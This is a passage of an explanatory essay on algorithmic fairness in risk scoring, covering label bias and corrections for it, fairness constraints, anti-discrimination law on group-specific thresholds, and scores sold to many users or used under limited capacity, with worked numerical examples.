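Selective labels can reverse the direction of a bias. Suppose that half the defendants with the same recorded features have a 20% risk of missing court and half have a 40% risk, and that judges can tell them apart using facts missing from the data. The judges release white defendants whose risk is below 50%, but black defendants only if their risk is below 30%. Then 30% of released white defendants miss court, compared with 20% of released black defendants. A model trained on these outcomes with race as a feature would predict a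 20% risk for black defendants, although their true average risk is 30%. Rambachan and colleagues report that, quite generally, when judges use information that the model lacks, the more they discriminate against a group, the more the resulting model favours it.

Filling in missing outcomes with estimates can also distort parity tests. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives the size of the error for equal opportunity. If the completed records contain only 80% as many positive outcomes as really occurred in one group, that group's measured true positive rate will be 1.25 times the real one. A model could therefore pass the test when the groups' real true positive rates differ, or fail it when they are equal.

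### What equal averages correct

In the variation with false records, the unconstrained average is wrong by 0.12 in group A and by 0 in group B. A constraint that gives both groups an average of 0.34 makes both averages wrong by 0.06. The constraint removes the false gap between the groups but not the error in level, because it contains no information about which group's records are wrong. If the true rate were 40% in both groups and B's records had missed 120 cases, the data and the constrained average would be the same, but 0.34 would be too low for both groups.

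The effect on individual scores depends on where the false records are. Suppose 30% of A's recorded cases are false at each feature value. The true risks in A are then 14% and 42%, instead of the recorded 20% and 60%. The next table compares three sets of scores with the true risks. The second comes from the earlier penalty on the gap in average scores, and the third is the best set under independence.

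| Average squared distance from the true risk | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained scores | 0.0180 | 0 | 0.0090 |
| Equal average scores | 0.0055 | 0.0037 | 0.0046 |
| Independence | 0.0084 | 0.0120 | 0.0102 |

Equalizing the averages roughly halves the overall error, so a constrained score can be closer to the truth. But it makes group B's scores less accurate, since they were exactly right before. Requiring independence produces slightly more error than using no constraint. The true risks have the same average in both groups but different distributions, and independence doubles the scores of 300 people in group B whose true risk is 20%.

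A constraint is therefore most likely to help when the true outcomes satisfy it. Two papers state this assumption and prove its consequences.

### Jiang and Nachum on recovering true probabilities

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true chances satisfy a chosen parity criterion. They also assume that whoever recorded the outcomes tried to be accurate but was biased. In mathematical terms, the recorded chances are as close as possible to the true ones, given the amount of bias. Closeness here means KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is based on log loss. It follows that

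true odds = recorded odds × e^(λc),

where the odds are the chance of the outcome divided by the chance of its absence, c depends on the parity criterion, and λ on the amount of bias. With several criteria, λc becomes a sum.

A modeller can apply this correction by giving some records more weight, without changing any labels. She starts with equal weights, trains a model, measures how far it violates the criterion, adjusts λ, and repeats. Jiang and Nachum prove that with the correct λ, a sufficiently flexible model approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. The result applies to probabilities as well as decisions, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. With ten features, halving the error bound would require about 17 million times as much data.

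For two groups of equal size and demographic parity, the formula divides the odds in one group and multiplies them in the other by the same factor. In the variation, a factor of 1.37 makes the averages equal:

| | True risk | Recorded rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low feature value | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| A, high feature value | 42% | 60% | 52% |
| B, low feature value | 20% | 20% | 26% |
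| B, high feature value | 60% | 60% | 67% |

Both averages are again about 0.34. The method doesn't recover the true risks because its assumption spreads the bias over both groups, while only A's records are wrong here. The assumption also depends on group size. If one group made up 10% of the population, the formula would shift that group's log-odds nine times as far as the majority's, whether or not its records were that much worse.

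Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits, where the true labels are known. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then required the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the correct rate. Their method classified 96.2% of test images correctly, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training, 94.1% for a conventional training constraint and 97.9% for training on the true labels.

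This is good evidence that reweighting can undo label bias when the true rate is known. But a court or bank with biased records usually doesn't know that rate, and requiring equality between groups doesn't reveal it. On the COMPAS data, demographic parity raised the method's error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%, measured against recorded reoffending. Without the true outcomes, nobody can tell whether the predictions moved closer to the truth.

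### Blum and Stangl on recovering the best decisions

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) avoid the problem of the unknown level by assuming that one group's records are correct. The other group's records may mislabel qualified people as unqualified or leave some people out. They also assume that the two groups have equal base rates, that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each, and that its errors are equally common everywhere. They defend equal base rates by pointing to some crimes that groups seem to commit at similar rates despite very different arrest rates.

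Suppose 3,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants seek a place. In each group, half have strong applications and half have weak ones. Of the strong applicants 80% are qualified, and of the weak ones 20%. The majority's records are correct, but a biased assessor has marked half of the qualified minority applicants as unqualified:

| | Applicants | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
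| Majority, strong | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Majority, weak | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| Minority, strong | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Minority, weak | 500 | 100 | 50 |

Only 40% of strong minority applicants are recorded as qualified, so ordinary training produces a rule that rejects every minority applicant. This violates equal opportunity, because the rule accepts 80% of the majority applicants recorded as qualified and none of those in the minority. The best rule accepts all strong applicants. It satisfies the constraint even on the biased records, accepting 1,200 of the 1,500 majority applicants recorded as qualified and 200 of the 250 in the minority, because the assessor mislabelled the same share of qualified people among strong and weak applicants.

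Rejecting everyone would also satisfy equal opportunity, but because the majority is large, it would make 1,750 errors measured against the records, compared with 950 for the best rule. Blum and Stangl prove that, given unlimited data, training with this constraint recovers the best rule whenever the minority is small enough and the labels are not too noisy. It is enough that the minority makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

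Other constraints fail in some of these cases. The best rule in the example violates equalized odds, because its false positive rate, measured against the recorded outcomes, is 20% for the majority and 40% for the minority. Demographic parity fails when qualified minority applicants are missing from the data, because the best rule then accepts a smaller share of the remaining minority applicants than of the majority applicants.

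The theorem covers decisions, not each applicant's probability of being qualified. Blum and Stangl also study a reweighting method that makes the minority's recorded qualification rate match the majority's. In the example, it triples the weight of minority applicants recorded as qualified. A model trained on the reweighted data would accept the right people, but it would score strong minority applicants at 0.67 and weak ones at 0.25, when their true chances of being qualified are 0.80 and 0.20.

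An institution that accepts these assumptions doesn't need a constraint in training. The unconstrained scores for the minority are 0.40 and 0.10, so lowering that group's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 selects the same people as the constraint would. The institution can also correct the scores. If the true rates are equal and the majority's records are right, a recorded rate of 25% instead of 50% means half of the qualified minority applicants were mislabelled. Doubling the minority's scores then gives the true chances of 0.80 and 0.20.

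### Changing the target

When a better record of the outcome exists, the simplest remedy is to predict that instead. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, without race as a feature, and changed only the outcome that each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model:

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
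|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of black patients in the highest-risk group. That group then accounted for more of the total illness but less of the total cost. The developer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

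A new target can also be biased. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a count of recorded conditions could still understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which again showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

In criminal justice, Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime instead of drug crime. The racial distribution of people arrested for violent offences is close to what researchers infer from victims' reports, and it also fits what people say about their own offending. For a lender, the recorded outcome may need no correction, because a missed payment is the event it wants to predict. But a court that wants to predict drug offences has no comparable record of the ones police never detect.

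### Modelling the measurement error

If no better target exists, an analyst can try to convert estimates of the recorded outcome into estimates of the true one. She needs to know how often the records are wrong, and for whom. Consider group A again, with 120 false records and a true rate of 28%. Two assumptions about where those false records fall give different risks:

| True risk in group A | Low feature value | High feature value |
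|---|---|---|
| False records are 30% of recorded cases at each value | 14% | 42% |
| One in six people without the outcome has a false record at each value | 4% | 52% |

With a threshold of 50%, an institution would flag nobody in A under the first assumption and 500 people under the second. Knowing the group's total error rate is not enough to tell which assumption is right. An audit could, if investigators can establish what really happened in a sample of cases. They would find that 30% of the recorded cases with the low feature value are false if the first assumption holds, compared with 80% if the second does.

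Without an audit, the analyst needs other information. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) uses additional measurements that reflect the true outcome and are unaffected by the source of the bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets a modeller write assumptions about the bias into a program, for example that the labels are always correct for one group. The assumptions are then easier to inspect, though they may still be wrong.

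Some researchers instead limit the features a model can use, so that it is less able to reproduce the bias. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes admissions models trained on deliberately biased labels. Models that used general-purpose numerical representations of the applications reproduced a gender or race bias, while models restricted to items from an assessment rubric did not. The restriction gave less protection when the bias favoured traits that are more common among men.

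Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that adding a feature can improve predictions of the recorded outcome while worsening predictions of the true outcome. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there detect a larger share of offences, so her record suggests that she has committed fewer offences than the other person. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, she is less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests would then raise her score because of her address, even though an accurate prediction of offending would lower it.

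This result limits the advice to predict the record as accurately as possible. Rambachan and colleagues can still recommend using every informative feature because their planner then adjusts for the bias she believes is in the record. If she believes that 30% of A's recorded cases are false at each feature value, she keeps the scores and raises A's threshold from 50% to about 71%. An institution that skips this step and treats a predicted arrest as a predicted offence may make better decisions without neighbourhood as a feature.

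Deciding whether to leave it out also requires an assumption about unrecorded behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests but not on true offending, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood. An institution in the same position can calculate its scores under each plausible assumption and publish the range. For the 500 people in A with the high feature value, the score would range from 42% if the first error pattern holds to 60% if the records are right.

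## When adjusting the decision is unlawful, suboptimal or out of the modeller's hands

An institution can favour a group in its decisions only if it is allowed to use group membership when making them. Employers and lenders often are not, and a firm that sells scores rarely controls its customers' thresholds. Even an institution that is free to adjust its decisions may start from a model too crude for any adjustment to work well.

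### Group-specific cut-offs in law

Title VII of the U.S. Civil Rights Act (*§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code) prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-off scores, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban, introduced in 1991, ended within-group norming. It covers both scores and cut-offs, so an employer cannot avoid it by moving the adjustment from the threshold into the score. If a court regards a hiring model as an employment-related test, the ban would seem to cover a model that takes race as an input and produces parity-constrained scores.

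The same statute makes employers liable for disparate impact. If a practice excludes one group more than another, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and may still lose if it refused a suitable alternative. Employers therefore have to watch for unequal results but can't correct them with group-specific cut-offs.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics, and *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) interprets it as ruling out group-specific thresholds too. The Act's regulations also contained an "effects test" for lending policies that looked neutral but harmed one group more, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it on April 22, 2026 and declared that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12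 CFR Part 1002*). The CFPB also barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which had given lenders a way to favour disadvantaged groups.

The CFPB's rule took effect on July 21. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

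Such claims can still be brought under the Fair Housing Act and state laws. LexBlog's *CFPB Finalizes Regulation B Subpart A Rule Largely as Proposed* (2026) predicts that lenders will shift their checks towards disparate treatment and discrimination by proxy. Lenders now face less federal pressure to equalize results, but using group membership to do so is no less risky than before.

The European Union's equality directives forbid less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. They allow a neutral rule with unequal effects only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Member states may permit positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the EU's Court of Justice has kept this exception narrow. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for women among equally qualified candidates, provided the employer assessed each candidate individually. In *Abrahamsson*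 (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified women over better-qualified men. Setting a lower threshold for one group has much the same effect whenever someone from that group is selected over a person with a better score.

EU law can also restrict the estimate. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers set different premiums for women and men based on actuarial data.

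### Parity without looking at the group

A modeller who can't use the group at decision time may still be able to use it in training, by penalizing unequal selection rates. The finished model then receives only the other features. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods disparate learning processes and argue that they reach the same end as group-specific decisions by using other features as proxies for the group. If the features fully reveal the group, a flexible model can reconstruct it and apply any group-specific rule. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people whose features resemble those of the disadvantaged group.

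Suppose the clinic with 700 places must select groups A and B at the same rate without using group membership. Because high values of its one feature are more common in A, it has to ignore the feature and choose 700 of the 2,000 people at random. It then reaches about 238 cases, compared with 360 under group-specific cut-offs.

Now add hair length, which has nothing to do with the illness. Within each group it is unrelated to risk, but 80% of B and 20% of A have long hair. The best group-blind rule with equal selection rates gives out the places like this:

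| | 60% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long hair | All 260 people | 194 of 740 |
| Short hair | 246 of 440 | None of 560 |

This rule reaches about 342 cases, far more than the lottery but fewer than group-specific cut-offs. It also reorders people within each group. In group B, about 18 short-haired people with a 60% risk get no place, while about 168 long-haired people with a 20% risk do.

Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring using data that included applicants' hair length. Employers in the simulated past had hired on experience alone, and women averaged 5 years' experience, compared with 11 for men. A model trained for parity hired men and women at nearly equal rates, but it rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience, even though applicants with that much experience had previously had a 99% chance of being hired. It also accepted some long-haired men with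 too little experience.

The researchers found a milder version in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, after they had changed a quarter of the admitted women's records to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). In the half of the applicants kept for testing, the constraint changed 43 admissions to rejections, including 5 for women whose applications resembled men's. It raised the women's admission rate from 71.4% of the men's to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Group thresholds reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% with a loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

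*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated subfields, such as machine learning. A measure meant to help women may therefore leave a woman who applies to study machine learning worse off.

None of this makes group-specific cut-offs lawful, but it weakens the case for using group-blind parity training to get round the law, because disparate treatment also covers intentional discrimination through proxies, such as literacy tests for voters. A court might accept a model trained this way as careful test design or reject it as discrimination by proxy. The firm's scores are also hard to interpret because, as Lipton and colleagues write, it's "not clear what the outputs of the resulting classifiers actually signify."

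Without imposing a parity constraint, an employer can still look for job-related features that predict better, replace a biased target, or switch to an equally useful test whose results differ less between groups.

### When the first model discards what the correction needs

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where correcting a finished model works no better than guessing. In a version with 1,000 people, half have the outcome. Group P contains 90% of the people with the outcome and 10% of those without it, and everyone else is in group Q. In both groups, a feature is "yes" for 80% of people with the outcome and 20% of those without it.

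| Group and feature | People | With the outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, yes | 370 | 360 | 97.3% |
| P, no | 130 | 90 | 69.2% |
| Q, yes | 130 | 40 | 30.8% |
| Q, no | 370 | 10 | 2.7% |

A modeller trains a classifier to make as many correct decisions as possible. Everyone in P has a risk above 50% and everyone in Q has a risk below it, so the classifier flags all of P and none of Q. It makes 100 mistakes and does not use the feature.

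She then tries to correct these decisions to satisfy equalized odds. But the decisions depend only on a person's group, so the only way to equalize the error rates is to flag the same share of each group at random. On average, that misclassifies 500 of the 1,000 people.

Constrained training would have found the much better rule of flagging everyone with a "yes". That rule makes only 200 mistakes and, in both groups, catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of other people.

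The gap disappears if the modeller stores the four risks instead of the decisions. A threshold of 80% in P and 20% in Q flags exactly the people with a "yes". More generally, any rule, however it was trained, flags some share of the people at each level of risk in each group. A lottery that flags the same shares gives the same expected numbers of true and false positives, and it needs only each person's risk and group. Adjusting the true risks can therefore match any constrained model on error rates and predictive values.

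Training with squared error or log loss does not guarantee this if the model is too simple. Suppose the model can use only one input. Training will select the group as that input, and the model will score everyone in P at 0.9 and everyone in Q at 0.1. These scores are perfectly calibrated within groups, and their average squared error is 0.090, not far above the 0.075 of the true risks. But correcting them for equalized odds leaves a constant score of 0.5, with an error of 0.25. A one-input model trained under the constraint would use the feature instead and have an error of 0.16.

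Woodworth and colleagues conclude that modellers must account for parity during learning, because the true risks can't be estimated exactly from finite data. Their method trains under an approximate constraint on half the data and corrects the result on the other half. Their advice is sound for a bank that has to use a very short scorecard, or a hospital with few records. An institution with more freedom can fit a more flexible model and keep its scores.

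The problem in the one-input model would show up in the AUC within each group, which is 0.5 in both, but not in a calibration test or overall accuracy. An institution that plans to adjust its decisions should therefore check how well the scores rank people within each group.

### Equal predictive values

Thresholds cannot meet every parity goal, even when scores are calibrated within groups. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, studied rules that equalize predictive values. With calibrated scores, the share of flagged people who have the outcome (the positive predictive value) is their average score. If everyone's score is their group's base rate, that average equals the base rate no matter whom the institution flags, so no rule can equalize positive predictive values between groups with different base rates.

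In the running example, a threshold of 0.5 gives a positive predictive value of 60% in both A and B, but only because the flagged people all have the same score. In group C, 700 people have a 10% risk and 300 have a 70% risk, so its positive predictive value at the same threshold is 70%. Nobody in A has a risk above 60%, so the institution can equalise the values only by lowering C's. If it still flags everyone in C with a 70% risk, it must also flag 60 people with a 10% risk.

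It would have to choose those 60 at random, because 700 people have the same score. Moving a threshold past a shared score changes the decision for everyone who has it, so hitting an exact target usually requires randomizing at the threshold. If scores vary continuously, a threshold for each group can equalize selection rates without randomization, though equalized odds may still require it.

Equalizing predictive values can also impose a stricter threshold on the disadvantaged group. In an example from Canetti and colleagues, scores estimate creditworthiness, and high scores are common in a privileged group and rare in a disadvantaged one. Suppose the density of scores rises linearly from zero in the privileged group and falls linearly to zero in the disadvantaged group. Then 77% of approved applicants in each group are creditworthy when the threshold is about 0.48 for the privileged group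 and 0.66 for the disadvantaged group. On the COMPAS data, equalizing positive predictive values likewise produced a more lenient rule for white defendants.

Constrained training cannot avoid these results. By the lottery argument, adjusting the true risks can achieve any predictive values that constrained training can, so the difficulty comes from the parity goal.

### Deferring some decisions

The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have the outcome. An institution cannot always equalize both positive and negative predictive values across groups, even with a separate threshold for each group. Canetti and colleagues address this by using two thresholds per group. The institution flags people above the upper threshold, clears those below the lower one, and defers everyone in between to another process, such as a parole board. Suitable thresholds equalize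 both predictive values among the people the institution decides on.

To equalize the error rates as well, the institution can defer people until those who remain have the same distribution of scores in both groups. In the running example, it could do this by deferring 300 people from each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 300 people with a 60% risk | 300 people with a 20% risk |
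| Decided, 20% risk | 500 | 500 |
| Decided, 60% risk | 200 | 200 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the institution flags 200 people in each group. In both groups, the positive predictive value is 60%, the negative predictive value 80%, the true positive rate 54.5% and the false positive rate 16.7%. The usual conflict between these measures disappears because both groups now have a base rate of 31.4% among the people the institution makes decisions about.

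The problem returns when we count the people deferred to the board. Someone in A with a 60% risk has a 60% chance of deferral, while someone in B with the same risk is never deferred. If the board has no information beyond the model's, the 300 people from A are still three times as likely to have the outcome as the 300 from B, and the impossibility results still apply to the process as a whole. Deferral is useful mainly if the board has better information. Even then, the lottery sends the board people whose outcomes the model could predict fairly confidently, when the board might have done more good with borderline cases.

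### One score for many users

A credit bureau or a maker of medical software may sell the same score to hundreds of customers and control none of their thresholds. Chen and Wu propose threshold-invariant parity for cases where the threshold may change. It requires parity at every possible cut-off. For independence, they show that if the densities of two groups' scores never differ by more than ε, the flagging rates at threshold t differ by at most

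ε · min(t, 1 − t),

which is never more than ε/2. Their penalty on differences between the score distributions aims to keep ε small. The finished model does not need group membership, although it may then rely on proxies. A customer who can't lawfully use two thresholds, or has no interest in fairness, would still select both groups at similar rates.

That guarantee holds only for a population like the one in the training data. Take the independence-constrained scores from the running example, which satisfy parity at every threshold. Suppose one customer is a specialist clinic that sees only people with the high feature value, all of whom have a 60% risk. Of the 500 people from group A, 300 score 0.4 and 200 score 0.6, while all 200 from group B score 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the clinic selects 40% of its group A patients and all of its group B patients. If the scores were accurate, every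 patient would score 0.6 and be selected.

With many users, it also matters more that scores can be read as probabilities, because each customer has to set a threshold that suits its own costs. With the constrained scores, a threshold of 0.3 flags too many people in B, while a threshold of 0.5 misses too many in A. The vendor can't correct these errors in advance, because their direction depends on each customer's threshold, which the vendor doesn't know.

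A vendor could instead supply the risk estimate and, separately, each person's rank within their group, labelled as a rank. Customers legally allowed to use the rank could then select equal shares of each group without mistaking it for a probability. This preserves more information than building parity into the only number supplied, but it leaves the choice to customers who may not care about equity, and regulation should give them a reason to care.

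### What a regulator should require

Rambachan and colleagues model a regulator who faces firms that build their own algorithms and make their own hiring decisions. Some of these firms are prejudiced. In the model, people with the same observed characteristics are equally productive on average, whatever their group. The regulator wants only to limit discrimination. She can't tell firms whom to hire, but she can restrict which characteristics they use.

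Without disclosure, the regulator faces a trade-off because each extra characteristic helps honest firms predict productivity but may also help a prejudiced firm identify and screen out members of the disadvantaged group. The best regulation then resembles traditional discrimination law. It bans disparate treatment and tests for disparate impact, whether firms use algorithms or human judgement, but it does not prevent all discrimination.

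Under full disclosure, firms reveal their data, their training procedure and their decision rule. The regulator can then see which characteristics predict productivity and make prejudiced and honest firms with the same prediction function follow the same hiring rule. She can safely allow any predictive characteristic, and discrimination in the model falls to zero.

This supports accurate estimation but not group-specific thresholds, since the regulator's only equity goal is to end discrimination. It also shows that auditing a vendor is not enough, because a lender could take the vendor's excellent score and apply a harsher cut-off to one group. The regulator would discover this only by seeing the lender's decision rule. By these standards, the CFPB has removed the disparate-impact test from its credit rules without the full disclosure that would make the test unnecessary.

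### A fixed number of places

When the law requires a single threshold, limited capacity leaves even less room to adjust it. Singh and colleagues tested a rule for this situation. The rule finds the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the gap between groups' true positive rates. If that threshold would flag more people than the institution can handle, the rule raises it until it no longer does.

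The researchers tried 9,000 combinations of settings on census, COMPAS and diabetes data, with capacity for 25% of people. Capacity determined the threshold in 80.8% of the combinations. That figure depends heavily on the chosen weights, because a high weight on false negatives lowers the preferred threshold until capacity becomes the limit. In a separate test, capacity determined the threshold in 32.2% of cases when the weight on false negatives was 0.5, and in all cases when it was 3 or more.

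Once capacity fixes the threshold, giving more weight to equity has no effect. Otherwise, a single threshold can still narrow the gap in true positive rates between groups, but this rule does so by flagging fewer people. On COMPAS, raising the weight on equity from 0.5 to 3 reduced the gap from 19.5 to 16.4 percentage points, but it also cut the share of cases caught from 32.5% to 26.2% and left capacity unused.

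Singh and colleagues also report that equalized odds caught only about 25% of cases, no more than a random draw would, while their own rule caught between 41% and 70%. Equalized odds probably did this badly because they used simple versions of parity for comparison. Their version of demographic parity flagged only 0.9% of the diabetes patients when it could have flagged 25%. In the running example, the clinic can treat 35% of people, so a random draw would reach 35% of the cases. The best rule that satisfies equalized odds would fill all 700 places and reach about 52%, compared with 62% for the best rule without parity. The equalized odds rule needs accurate scores and permission to treat the groups differently.

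If the clinic lacks that permission, a single threshold again selects 50% of A and 20% of B. The clinic can still narrow the gap by adding places. With 1,000 places, it could draw another 300 people by lot from those with a 20% risk, regardless of group. It would then select about 62% of A and 38% of B, and reach 60 more cases.
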